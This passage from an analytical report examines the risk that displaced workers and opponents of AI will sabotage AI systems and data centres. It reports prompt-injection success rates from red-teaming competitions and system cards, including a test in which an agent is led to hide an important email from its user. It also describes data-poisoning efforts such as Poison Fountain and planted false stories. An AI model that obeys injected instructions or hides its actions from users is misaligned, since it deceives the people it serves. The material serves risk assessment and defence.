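The other public prediction markets on attacks related to AI also cover different events. Manifold's *Will there be a terrorist attack against OpenAI before 2027?* requires an organised operation and the death of at least one employee. Its probability rose from 17% to 26% by April 2026, around the time of the attack on Altman's home, which looks too high for such a demanding definition and short period. Manifold's *Will we actually see someone bomb an AI datacenter before 2027?* stood at only 7% in June, although it also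 counted military strikes. Only three people had traded on it, so that price isn't reliable either.

One question, Manifold's *Will any advanced AI chip fabs or their key supply chains*, does mention workers. Traders gave a 25% chance of deliberate damage by 2028 that would delay chip production by more than a month. Damage by employees "going rogue" would count, but so would an act of war, and traders may have been thinking mostly about war.

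Security analysts have made vaguer predictions. RANE's *The Coming Violent Backlash Against AI* (2025) considered AI "very likely" to strengthen extremist ideologies and lead to violence in the coming years. The attacks of 2026 fit that prediction, but it would have been hard to prove wrong because it set no deadline or minimum level of violence. SOFX's *FBI, DHS Track ‘Anti-Tech Extremism’ as AI Backlash Grows* (2026) describes a warning from the New York Intelligence and Counterterrorism Bureau that AI might fuel large protests that turn into civil unrest. The Debrief's *New Report Highlights Official Concerns Over Anti-Tech Extremism in U.S* quotes the warning as covering five years, but "may fuel" is compatible with almost any probability. *Beyond Misuse* explicitly declines to predict how often or when violence will happen.

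### Leading indicators

A warning sign is useful only if it appears more often before a wave of sabotage than at other times. If a sign appears in 80% of the years before a wave and 20% of other years, seeing it multiplies the odds of a wave by four, so a forecast of 1% would rise to about 4%. Anger about AI is so common that it would raise the forecast much less.

For a campaign by displaced workers, the most useful signs are probably these:

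- Employers announce mass dismissals of experienced people in one occupation, particularly if the staff will keep working together for some time. This would combine a shared loss with a chance to organise.
- Employers or legislators reject a specific demand for protection. According to *Beyond Misuse*, the belief that lawful channels are closed is the most consistent precondition for violence, though the knitters' petition of 1812 failed without setting off a comparable new wave.
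- Anonymous threats set terms, such as restoring a rate of pay or withdrawing a system. The Luddites' letters often did this, whereas a general threat against AI gives an employer nothing to concede.
- Several employers in the same industry suffer similar damage within a few weeks, with the same name or demand attached. This would be the strongest sign, but it might come too late to be much use as a warning.

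Different signs matter for lone attackers and ideological groups. The Soufan Center's *Violent Threats and Data Center Resistance Accelerate* (May 2026) reported that the most extreme online rhetoric of the previous month had led to the targeting of individuals. Some of the most threatening posts concerned local decisions about data centres, and many people were frustrated by what they saw as official indifference. Very few people who post threats carry them out, so threats that name a person or an upcoming vote are probably more informative than the total number of hostile posts.

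## What hostile behaviour should operators of AI agents expect?

Operators should expect some people to withhold help from their agents or mislead them, and a few to plant hostile instructions in what the agents read. The best recent models resist most such instructions in tests, though not in every setting. Hardly any evidence ties attacks on agents to displaced workers. A small share of hostile people would do limited damage acting separately, but could cause a serious loss if they acted on the same day or against the same process.

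### How an agent depends on people

A power loom worked whether or not the neighbours approved of it. An AI agent needs people to tell it things, and it often has no way to check what they say. Four groups matter most:

- Colleagues brief the agent. They can leave out an exception that everyone in the office knows, or give it an account that is wrong.
- Customers and suppliers answer its questions. They can ignore it, insist on speaking to a person or give false answers.
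- Website owners publish the pages it reads. They can shut it out or show it something untrue.
- Reviewers rate its work, and managers use the ratings to decide whether to keep it. They can decline to give ratings or mark good work as bad.

Much of the withholding is lawful and unrelated to sabotage. By July 2025, more than a million customers of the internet company Cloudflare had chosen to block AI crawlers (programs that collect web pages, often to train AI), according to Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) in *Anti-AI in the Wild*. Similarly, a customer who asks for a human may just have a complicated problem.

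### How often do hidden instructions work?

Most measurements concern prompt injection, in which someone gives an agent instructions that its operator would not want it to follow. The attack is direct if the attacker talks to the agent, and indirect if the instructions are in material the agent reads, such as an email or a web page. Researchers measure the risk by red-teaming, which means inviting people to attack a system to find its weaknesses.

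*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a public competition in which almost 2,000 people attempted about 1.8 million attacks on 22 models. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3.4%. The paper's averages by type of attack are higher, at 27.1% for indirect attacks and 5.7% for direct ones, so they must use a different count of attempts. With ten tries drawn from a selected set of the attacks, the success rate approached 100% for most models.

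*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent did something harmful and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. In one scenario, the agent had to mark an email about an important deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and more capable models were not reliably safer.

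AI laboratories publish their own results in system cards, which describe how they tested a model. The figures below come from accounts by VentureBeat, Digital Applied (2026) and Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*.

| Model and date | Setting | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Coding, 200 tries | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Controlling a screen, one try, no safeguards | 17.8% |
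| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Controlling a screen, by the 200th try, no safeguards | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Controlling a screen, by the 200th try, with safeguards | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, in the June 2026 card | Coding, 200 tries per scenario | 2.09% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Coding, 200 tries per scenario | 0.41% |
| GPT-6 Sol, October 2026 | Indirect injection | 2.87% |
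| GPT-6 Sol, October 2026 | Direct injection | 0.01% |

The results for Opus 4.6 vary too much between settings for a single average to describe them. If every attempt had the same independent 17.8% chance of success, eight attempts would give a 79% chance of at least one success. Reaching 79% took about 200 attempts, so some situations within a setting were probably easy to exploit and others very hard.

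Attack success rates have generally fallen, but the tests differ too much to show a clear trend. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 achieved the best result so far on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, yet describes its overall resistance to attack as broadly comparable to that of Opus 4.8. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models have already "saturated" the commonly used tests, so a very low rate may mean that the test has become too easy.

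These figures are success rates among people who were trying to attack agents, some of them for a share of a $40,000 prize fund, so they don't show how often anyone attacks an agent in ordinary use. They also leave out the simplest kinds of hostility, such as a supplier lying about a delivery date, which requires no hidden instructions.

### The Poison Fountain campaign

Opponents of AI have also tried to damage models by corrupting their training data. Poison Fountain, a project that became public in January 2026, offers website owners faulty text and code to show to AI crawlers. Futurism reported that its supporters see AI as a threat to humanity, so their stated aim is not to protect jobs. An anonymous source quoted in the press said they work for major American AI companies, but this is hard to check, as is CLODO's similar claim.

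The Poison Fountain campaign seems to rely heavily on its developer, who wrote more than half of the posts on the Reddit forum devoted to it, according to Zhang and colleagues. Claims that the service worked appeared in 39.5% of the threads there, and doubts in 16.3%. Across 931,640 posts from 25 Reddit forums, they found 3,312 that discussed a specific action or tool against AI, and only 4.6% of those concerned data poisoning.

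Faulty material can harm a model only if a crawler collects it, filters let it pass, and it changes what the model learns. Zhang and colleagues found that Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers draw on, had collected 564 documents from three web addresses serving the output of anti-AI tools. They found only one page in FineWeb, a published training dataset, and it came from a different tool.

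In one test, about two-thirds of Poison Fountain's code samples contained invented facts, misused functions or broken logic, but 93.6% passed a public set of filters, almost the same share as for real code (95.0%). AI companies may use stricter filters of their own. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) notes more generally that filtering may remove planted text before training begins.

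Neither study measures what Poison Fountain did to a finished model. Earlier research cited by Zhang and colleagues found that 250 documents were enough to plant a hidden weakness in models with up to 13 billion parameters. But researchers designed those documents for that purpose, whereas Poison Fountain spreads errors of many kinds, so its effect could be much smaller.

An operator who rents a model from an AI company can do little about its training data. False information on live web pages is a more immediate problem, because an agent can read it the day it is posted.

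### Do the lessons of machine-breaking carry over?

Machine-breakers often chose their targets by how the owner behaved. Hobsbawm notes that the Wiltshire shearmen of 1802 went after unpopular clothiers. Some opponents of AI make similar distinctions. Ars Technica's *AI haters build tarpits to trap and trick AI scrapers* describes a developer who released a tool against crawlers after Facebook's crawlers made more than 30 million requests to his website. He wanted companies to obey the rules that website owners publish for crawlers, so he would have had less reason to act against a company that already did.

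Good conduct offers less protection against people who object to AI as such. The protection also depends on what the public believes. Jedlička argues that whether AI caused a round of layoffs matters less than who people think was responsible. A firm that introduces an agent soon after cutting staff for some other reason could still get the blame.

The lesson from machine-breaking that probably carries over best is that insiders know the weak points. Hobsbawm suggests that cloth workers may have preferred to destroy expensive wool or cloth rather than looms. People who work alongside an AI agent know which of its tasks nobody checks and which deadlines the firm can't miss.

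In the competition, Dziemian and colleagues let contestants see the whole conversation before the attack and told them exactly what they had to make the agent do. Few strangers would know so much, which is one reason the researchers treat their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single attempt. The bound is less reassuring when the attacker is a hostile employee, who might know nearly as much as the contestants did. But employees are also easier to identify, because they usually brief agents from named accounts.

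It is harder to say whether communities would shield attackers, as Nottinghamshire shielded the Luddites. A loosely similar modern case is a Reddit group with 46,000 followers that spreads absurd stories for AI systems to repeat. According to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026), Reddit took no action because it considered the posts satire. But a company risks little by tolerating a joke, so this is weak evidence that anyone would protect a real saboteur.

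Online attackers rely more on anonymity than on loyalty. Members of anti-AI forums often doubt them, expressing scepticism in 46% of the threads that announced new tools, and opponents sometimes report them. Office workers who know and like one another seem more likely to keep a colleague's secret, but there is no good evidence yet that they have kept quiet about a colleague's attack on an agent.

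### Why average error rates mislead

Suppose an agent handles 1,000 tasks a day, each with one counterpart (the person it deals with), and 1% of the counterparts are hostile. That makes ten hostile counterparts a day, or 300 in a 30-day month. Assume to begin with that each of them spoils a task. The costs here are invented:

- Putting a spoiled task right costs $200, and the staff can deal with 30 a day.
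- Any further spoiled task that day misses its deadline and costs $2,000.
- Fifty of the day's tasks are payments to suppliers. If more than five go wrong, the firm has to stop all payments and check them, which costs $50,000.

If the hostile counterparts act independently, the number of spoiled tasks will usually be between 4 and 16 a day. The chance of more than 30 is under one in ten million, and the chance of more than five spoiled payments is about one in 90,000. The firm can therefore expect to pay only for repairs:

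300 × $200 = $60,000

If all ten hostile counterparts choose payments on the same day, the agent's failure rate that day is still 1%, but a fifth of the payments go wrong and the firm has to stop them. The month's loss rises to $110,000.

If all 300 act on the same day instead, they spoil nearly a third of its tasks, including about 15 payments:

30 × $200 + 270 × $2,000 + $50,000 = $596,000

| How hostile counterparts act | Spoiled tasks in the month | Average failure rate | Loss |
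|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 300 | 1% | $60,000 |
| Ten choose payments on one day | 300 | 1% | $110,000 |
| All 300 choose the same day | 300 | 1% | $596,000 |

The monthly failure rate is the same in each case, so an operator who watched only that number would see no difference. Coordination increases the loss because a firm can fix only so many mistakes at a time. If every spoiled task cost $200 however many there were, the loss would be $60,000 in each case.

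An average loss can also hide the danger. If there were a 1% chance each month that all 300 would act on one day, the expected monthly loss would rise by only about 9%, to $65,360, even though a month in which that happened would cost ten times as much as a normal one.

Hidden instructions would spoil far fewer tasks than this. At the 2.87% rate that Cross reports for GPT-6 Sol, 300 attempts on one day would spoil about nine tasks, which would cost roughly $1,700 to fix. But this estimate assumes that each attempt succeeds or fails independently. If everyone used the same attack, it might work every time or not at all. A 2.87% chance of losing $596,000 is an expected loss of about $17,100, again ten times as much for the same average failure rate.

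Real attacks probably fall somewhere in between. Dziemian and colleagues found strategies that worked in 21 of their 41 scenarios and on several families of models, so an attack that succeeds once is more likely than average to succeed again. The 2.87% figure also doesn't cover people who lie or refuse to answer, who may succeed much more often.

Opponents of AI can coordinate through shared software without meeting. Poison Fountain's developer released 11 new versions between February and June 2026, and every participating website started using each one automatically. Jedlička points out that workers who lose jobs to AI are often skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than earlier displaced workers. This is a reason to take coordinated sabotage seriously, but staff surveys have not yet found employees coordinating against AI.

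### Grievance, fraud, pranks and tests

A false answer can look the same in a log whether the person who gave it was angry, greedy, joking, running a test or mistaken. OECD's *AI Data Poisoning Threatens National Security and Public Safety in China* (2026), an AI-generated summary from its incident monitor, describes a covert industry that plants false data in large AI models, which sounds more like a business than a protest.

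The Reddit group's best-known success was a prank. In June 2026 its members posted that Donald Trump had died of rabies after a bite from the vice-president, whose age they gave as 205. AI summaries on the search engine DuckDuckGo repeated the claim that he had died for a time. Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, told AdNews that companies do something similar when they try to get AI systems to mention their brands.

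Tests can also be mistaken for sabotage. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a false article about hot-dog-eating reporters. Within 24 hours, leading chatbots were repeating it. They had probably found the article on the web, because 24 hours is too soon for it to have affected their training, despite what Schneier's title suggests.

Operators can often learn more about the motive for an incident from its circumstances than from the log entry. Fraud usually brings somebody money or an advantage. Pranksters want an audience, and honest testers normally tell the operator what they found. A grievance is more likely if the trouble begins during a dispute, comes with a demand and stops when the firm settles. These signs can mislead, though, since an employee with a grievance may also steal.

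Angry language is a poor predictor of who will act. In the forums that Zhang and colleagues studied, people who posted about actions against AI were more likely than others to have posted something abusive (27.4% against 11.4%). Most of that difference arose because they posted more often and used forums that were more hostile. Among people who posted about equally often in the same forum, those who discussed such actions were less likely to have posted something abusive.

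There is very little evidence that displaced workers are attacking agents. Jedlička treats data poisoning as an early form of collective resistance, but says its aim is to halt the development of advanced AI. The security company Vectra AI found no figure for how often data poisoning happens in any source it checked for its guide, *Data poisoning*, so the share that comes from people who have lost work is unknown.

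Artists are the closest match so far. Many fear that image generators will take their work, and some use tools that alter their own pictures so that AI models learn the wrong things from them. One of these tools, Nightshade, had 250,000 downloads within five days of its release, which suggests far more interest than Poison Fountain has attracted. But a download does not show that the person had lost any work. The artists are also trying to stop image generators from training on their pictures, not to attack agents that answer customers or pay invoices.

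## What lowers the risk of sabotage, and at what cost?

Employers can probably make sabotage by workers less likely if they reduce what those workers lose, but the evidence is mostly historical and rarely isolates the effect of one measure. Guards, backups and insurance limit the damage from any attacker, though guards can push attackers towards other targets. For most individual employers, sabotage is too unlikely to justify large payments to displaced workers on security grounds alone. Governments have good reason to investigate threats, but some agencies have treated lawful criticism of AI as a warning sign, which could add to people's grievances.

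### Slower introduction

An employer that introduces AI in stages gives staff time to retire, retrain or move before the software takes over their work, but delay seems to help mainly when new jobs appear in the meantime. Threshing machines spread for about twenty years before 1830, and labourers in southern England still had little other winter work when the riots began. On the Pacific docks, change was peaceful while cargo was growing, and the long strike of 1971 came after working hours had fallen.

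American legislators have so far slowed the building of data centres more than the use of AI at work. According to a summary by the law firm McGuireWoods, *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026), more than 100 local governments had banned or restricted data centres by August 2026, and New York had imposed the first statewide moratorium on the largest ones. The firm values the blocked or delayed projects at $64 billion. Delaying all of them for a year would cost about $5 billion if investors could otherwise have earned 8% a year on that money. It is too early to tell whether these limits have made violence less likely, and they don't help people who have already lost their jobs.

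### Retraining and placement

Governments have a poor record of retraining workers displaced by robots or trade. The evidence for helping people into other jobs is stronger. Resistance to the spinning jenny in Lancashire faded as the cotton industry hired more people, and threshing machines were less strongly linked to riots near manufacturing towns. But both findings come from places that already had jobs, so they don't show that a placement scheme can have the same effect where jobs are scarce.

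The occupations closest to a displaced worker's old one may also be exposed to AI, so an employer's offer of a specific job is worth more to the worker than funding for a training course.

### Compensation and welfare

Hans-Joachim Voth, who co-wrote the study of threshing machines, argues that welfare support becomes more important as technology destroys more jobs. In the American Economic Association's *Kill the machines* (2020), he compares unrest to a wildfire. Someone will always throw a match, so it is more useful to ask why the forest was dry. He thinks welfare lets a country keep the gains from new machines while making sure that "people don't lose out too much".

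The article adds that most occupations lost since the Industrial Revolution, such as telephone operator, employed only a few per cent of the workforce. Threshing had kept much of the farm workforce busy for months. If that difference explains the riots, support matters most when many people in one place lose work at the same time.

Voth's argument is plausible, but the study measured the effect of machines on riots, not the effect of relief. Better support comes from Randall and Newman, who found that raising wages and poor relief in advance helped moderate the protests of 1830 in north-west Wiltshire, though this covers only one district in one winter. Machine-breaking also stayed rare after Parliament made poor relief harsher in 1834, which is evidence against the argument.

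Legislators have also proposed compensation for people affected by data centres. S&P Global (2026) describes a Pennsylvania bill, which the state House had passed by May, that would make data centres of 100 megawatts or more pay $500,000 a year towards poor households' energy bills. Shared among 10,000 households, that would be $50 each. Daily Caller News Foundation reports that Larry Fink, chief executive of the investment firm BlackRock, has valued a one-gigawatt data centre at $50 billion to $75 billion. At that rate, a 100-megawatt site would be worth at least $5 billion, and the yearly payment would be at most 0.01% of its value.

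### Sharing gains and consulting people

Workers who share the gains from a technology have a reason to want it to succeed. Weavers who owned a small spinning jenny kept what it earned, and the Pacific dockworkers' union accepted new technology in 1960 in exchange for a fund worth $29 million. Both industries were growing at the time, which makes it hard to know how much of the calm came from sharing. Sharing might also help with a problem specific to AI, where people hold back knowledge when they learn that a system could use it to replace them. Researchers have not yet tested whether a share of the profits would change that.

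Consultation has somewhat better historical support, at least when it could change the outcome. The Nottinghamshire attacks largely stopped while the hosiers' agreement of 1811 held, whereas the London weavers of 1675 burned the looms after magistrates repeatedly refused to ban them. If an employer consults workers only after making every important decision, the result is likely to resemble the London case.

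According to McGuireWoods, Pennsylvania now requires local governments to consent to a data centre before the state will issue its own permits. A firm could give its staff similar power by letting them delay a system that fails an agreed test or choose which tasks it takes over first. Neither arrangement would satisfy an anarchist cell that wants no data centres at all, and a vote that goes against one angry resident may still lead to violence, as in Indianapolis.

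### Guards and access limits

American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) argues that data centres have become more valuable targets for physical attack as government agencies and infrastructure operators come to rely on AI. It recommends that Congress update data-centre security. Some of the danger comes from foreign states. CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* mentions Iranian drone attacks on Amazon data centres. Senator Tom Cotton has proposed letting private owners of critical sites use counter-drone equipment against a "credible threat", but this would do little to stop sabotage by an employee with a pass.

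Physical protection works, as the failed Luddite attack on Rawfolds Mill showed, but attackers may then target people instead. Lubrano therefore recommends protecting executives and researchers as well as buildings, and basing that protection on an assessment of who is in danger. Full-time guards for every engineer or councillor would be unaffordable.

A firm can reduce the damage that one insider can do by restricting who may change important data and requiring a second person to approve the riskiest actions. These limits slow down honest employees and can't protect equipment that people must handle to do their jobs, such as the presses at *The Washington Post*. They can also conflict with fair treatment, because a long notice period gives people who are losing their jobs time to find work but leaves them inside the firm while they are angry. Moving them to less sensitive tasks on full pay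 would reduce the risk without shortening the notice period.

### Spare capacity and human work

Spare capacity helps against accidents and every kind of attacker. Lubrano calls for enough redundancy that no single failure brings down a whole system. A 2025 attack on power pylons near the Adlershof technology park in Berlin shows what can happen without it. Lubrano writes that the attack cut off tens of thousands of households for days and caused tens of millions of euros in damage.

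A second data centre may not be enough to protect a firm that depends on AI, because two services that run on the same model could fail together. *The Invisible Backbone* (2026), a report by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that only a handful of companies build the models that other industries rely on, so a weakness in one model can spread widely. To have a real backup, the firm would need to pay for a different model and test it regularly, or be able to do the work without AI.

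Many organisations may be losing the option of having people take over again. That works only if the firm still employs people who know the job and have practised it recently. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that operators of American critical infrastructure are adopting AI faster than they can guard against the risks.

The earlier example of hostile counterparts gives an idea of what human backup is worth. When 300 of them acted on one day, the firm lost $596,000, mainly because its staff could repair only 30 tasks. If they could have repaired all 300, the loss would have been:

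300 × $200 + $50,000 = $110,000

Backup staff would therefore save $486,000 on such a day. But if the chance of such a day is 1% a month, the expected saving is only $4,860 a month, about enough for one modest salary. So the backup staff would have to do other useful work, such as checking the agent's output or handling its hardest cases. Keeping experienced people in those jobs would also leave fewer of them with a grievance.

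### Insurance

Insurance pays for damage but does not prevent it, and ordinary policies may not pay for damage by rioters. McLarens' *The rise of political violence and the impact on business interruption* (2026) explains that standard cover for lost income often excludes political violence. Firms buy extensions or separate policies for war, insurrection, strikes, riots and civil commotion. Insured losses from strikes, riots and civil commotion were almost nothing in 2013 but totalled more than $8 billion between 2020 and 2024, according to a Howden Re estimate in Bloomberg's *Rich World's Growing Civil Unrest Has an Insurance Sting* (2026). These losses vary greatly from year to year because one event can account for much of the total.

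Data centres are difficult to insure because so much value is in one place. Building one site can cost $20 billion before the owner installs the technology, according to Swiss Re's *Insuring AI* (2026). The ratings agency AM Best expects data centres to need more cover than the property market has ever had to provide (Frank, 2026, *Data centers’ insurance needs ‘may be difficult to meet,’ report says*). Yet the insurance broker Lockton, in its *Data Centre Market Update* (2026), described conditions early in the year as favourable to buyers, with new insurers competing on price. Both could be true if insurers compete for ordinary sites but can't fully cover the largest.

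Several insurers usually cover a large site, and Law360 (2026) warns that their policies may differ in wording and claims procedures. These differences could cause particular trouble after sabotage, because a policy might treat the same fire as a riot, terrorism or a crime by staff, depending on whether a crowd, an anarchist cell or an angry employee started it. The owner should settle these definitions before buying, and should ask whether the policy covers attacks on power lines outside the site.

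Most large policies are private contracts, so public reports reveal more about the market than about the terms of any one data centre's policy. Insurers also have little experience of such claims. The analytics firm Synthetik argues in Insurance Day's *Insurers should adopt new models for data centre attacks* that insurers need more detailed models of the possible losses. Beazley, an insurer that promotes riot and political-violence cover, asked whether opposition to AI would turn physical in 2026. It had a commercial reason to ask, but the attacks that year suggest the question was reasonable.

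### When would transition payments pay for themselves?

Suppose an employer plans to replace 200 people with AI agents and could pay each of them $25,000 to help with the change, or $5 million in total. Suppose also that an attack would cost $500 million, the estimated damage from the warehouse fire in California. If the payments would prevent any attack, they break even when the probability of an attack times its loss equals their cost:

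p × $500 million = $5 million, so p = 1%

Payments would not prevent every attack. If *C* is their cost, *L* the loss and *e* the share of attacks they prevent, the break-even probability is:

p = C ÷ (e × L)

The table uses invented values for *e*, for the insurance and for the other benefits.

| Assumptions | Net cost | Loss to the employer | Attacks prevented | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
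| Payments always work | $5 million | $500 million | 100% | 1% |
| Payments work half the time | $5 million | $500 million | 50% | 2% |
| The same, but insurance covers 80% | $5 million | $100 million | 50% | 10% |
| The same as the second row, but a smaller attack | $5 million | $50 million | 50% | 20% |
| The same as the second row, with $4 million of other benefits | $1 million | $500 million | 50% | 0.4% |

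The real probability for one employer is probably far below any of these. Take the illustrative forecast of a 4% chance of an American campaign within five years, and assume that it would hit 20 of 10,000 similar workplaces. The chance for each workplace is then:

4% × 20 ÷ 10,000 = 0.008%

That is an expected loss of $40,000, so spending $5 million on payments that halved it would save $20,000. Lone attackers would add to the risk, but the risk would have to be 250 times as high to reach the 2% in the second row.

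An employer is therefore likely to need other reasons to pay, such as fairness, keeping experienced people until the new system works, or getting honest information from them. These benefits are much more certain than preventing an attack, and the last row shows how much they change the result. The calculation also changes for an employer that is already in a bitter dispute and receives threats with specific demands. But paying only after a threat could encourage more threats, so it is better to offer payment at the start.

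The formula also applies to guards. If $5 million of protection stopped 80% of attacks, the break-even probability would be 1.25%. If half of the prevented attacks moved to someone else's equally valuable site, the break-even probability for society would be 2.5%. An owner's calculation can also leave out harm to others, such as the households that lost power in the Berlin attacks.

The risk of sabotage alone is a weak reason for a government to spend more on welfare. If the chance of a sabotage campaign is 4%, a $1 billion programme that halved it would break even only if a campaign cost $50 billion. Voth's case for welfare spending depends on the wider costs of unrest, and machine-breaking was a small part of those even in 1830.

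### Police files on critics of AI

American agencies began writing about "anti-tech extremism" before the attacks of April 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Leaks reveal US authorities concerned about the rise of 'anti-tech extremists'* describes leaked documents in which the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the FBI and local police look for signs of violence. A clear example is a bulletin of 4 December 2025 from the Delaware Valley Intelligence Center, a fusion center in Philadelphia where police share intelligence with other agencies.

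The bulletin judged that violent extremists were "likely interested in targeting" AI data centres. It expressed "medium confidence" in the threat but acknowledged having no specific information about plans to attack local sites (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Philly police said anti-AI posts on social media suggest data centers could*, 2026). Some of the posts it cited were alarming, including talk of visiting data centres with explosives, but Sledge and Biddle (2026), in *Philly Cops Admit That They’re Tracking “First Amendment Activity” Critical of AI*, also found a Facebook meme and references to an anti-robot movement in the novel *Dune*.

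The bulletin also listed "disruptive First Amendment activity", meaning constitutionally protected speech and protest, as an indicator of risk. A police spokesman told the Inquirer that such assessments are meant to make officers aware of possible threats and do not treat lawful speech as criminal. Paul Hetznecker, a civil rights lawyer, called the bulletin an attempt to "demonize community opposition". His concern has a precedent in the same state. In 2010 Pennsylvania's governor apologised after its homeland security office hired a private firm that reported on opponents of fracking.

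Private firms are again selling this kind of information. Boguslaw (2026) reports that RANE, a risk-analysis company, offered a federal energy regulator a study of "anti-technology sector sentiment" in March 2025. In July 2026, Liferaft published a report on thousands of posts it had scanned for anger at AI executives and opposition to data centres. Boguslaw notes that a peaceful protest by hundreds of people in San Francisco that month would have matched what these firms look for. Krištopaitytė (2026) alleges that Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists. A system that looks for threats against named employees would be much easier to defend than one that tracks critics in general.

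### Critical-infrastructure status

The United States has 16 critical-infrastructure sectors, such as energy and water, whose loss would seriously harm security, the economy or public health. In August 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation asked the president to add AI to the list. The group argues that existing rules don't address threats such as data poisoning or the risk of one failure spreading through many industries, and it wants a lead agency and security standards. At a House hearing that spring, Representative Andy Ogles had complained that nobody knew which agency was responsible for data centres (ClearanceJobs, 2026).

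A designation would give companies access to federal services, often free, including help after an attack and intelligence about threats. Former officials told CyberScoop they expected leading AI companies to get this status eventually, but had doubts about creating a new sector. Matt Hayden, who worked on cyber risk at DHS, predicted that departments would fight over which of them would lead the new sector. He noted that a programme introduced in July already lets the government's cybersecurity agency add individual companies to existing sectors.

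Critics worry about what information companies and agencies would share. *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters* (Boguslaw, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say the main effect of designation would be more surveillance of people who criticise AI. That prediction is uncertain, because the published case for designation is mostly about cyberattacks, foreign governments and supply chains. But addressing those concerns doesn't require information about peaceful protesters, and a law could bar companies and agencies from sharing it with little loss of security.

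Tougher penalties raise a similar problem. ALEC's *Critical Infrastructure Security Act*, a model law for states to copy, would punish sabotage more severely while protecting lawful protest and labour activity. Earlier laws have gone further. One that Alabama passed in 2022 could make a nonprofit liable for supporting a protest near infrastructure if some participants trespass, according to ICNL's *US Protest Law Tracker*. The hangings and transportations that followed the Luddite and Swing outbreaks give little reason to expect longer sentences to deter much sabotage.

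### Claims of foreign influence

Some American officials attribute opposition to data centres to China. In June 2026 Cotton asked the Justice Department to investigate a network of foreign actors that he said was trying to manipulate public opinion, and senior House Republicans asked the FBI for a briefing. President Trump wrote in September of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI. Klippenstein (2026) reports in *Feds Target AI Critics As “Foreign Agents”* that two days later the Justice Department warned that people who further a foreign power's goals in public, including at demonstrations, must notify the government or risk prosecution. The warning named no particular protests, and Klippenstein inferred the connection with AI.

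Foreign governments have a motive to slow American AI, and covert funding would be worth investigating, but the public evidence for it is thin. Cotton's main example was a group of left-wing nonprofits linked to an American businessman in Shanghai. The Bitcoin Policy Institute, which campaigns for American computing infrastructure, cites two Chinese government affiliates who spoke at a Senate panel on AI in April, but speaking at a public panel is not covert influence. Even a real influence operation would not explain why residents object to noise, higher bills or a building near their homes.

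The Brennan Center's *La versión de Trump sobre el “terrorismo doméstico”* (2026) warns that presidential orders on domestic terrorism allow investigations of people who merely oppose the administration's policies or give money to causes that oppose them. An opponent of a data centre who expects to be treated as a foreign agent may avoid the hearings and petitions that offer an alternative to violence.

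### Security and civil liberties

Monitoring may lower the risk because attackers sometimes reveal their intentions. Moreno-Gama had reportedly suggested killing chief executives months before the attack on Altman's home. People have also shot at a councillor's house and set fire to a data centre site, so police can't dismiss every threat as exaggeration.

Screening angry posts for likely attackers would flag mostly harmless people, because so few angry people are dangerous. Suppose that a million people post angrily about AI and ten of them would attack. A screening method that caught nine of the ten and wrongly flagged only 1% of the rest would still flag about 10,000 harmless people, or about 1,100 for each attacker it caught. Investigating them all would waste police time and intimidate many lawful critics. Starting from specific threats, such as those that name a person, a place or a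 date, would produce a much shorter list but could miss attackers who say nothing beforehand.

Lubrano supports action against violent networks but warns against treating legitimate concerns about jobs, the environment or loss of control as security threats. In his view, this would confirm what the most radical groups already say about surveillance and repression, and help them recruit. He wants companies and governments to negotiate with peaceful critics, partly because people whom progress harms "deserve a voice in shaping it". He does not measure how often heavy-handed policing radicalises people, and the British record is mixed. Arrests set off new violence among the weavers in 1726–27, while troops quickly ended the Wiltshire riots of 1830. Those troops faced crowds already breaking machines, so their success does not support monitoring people who have only complained.
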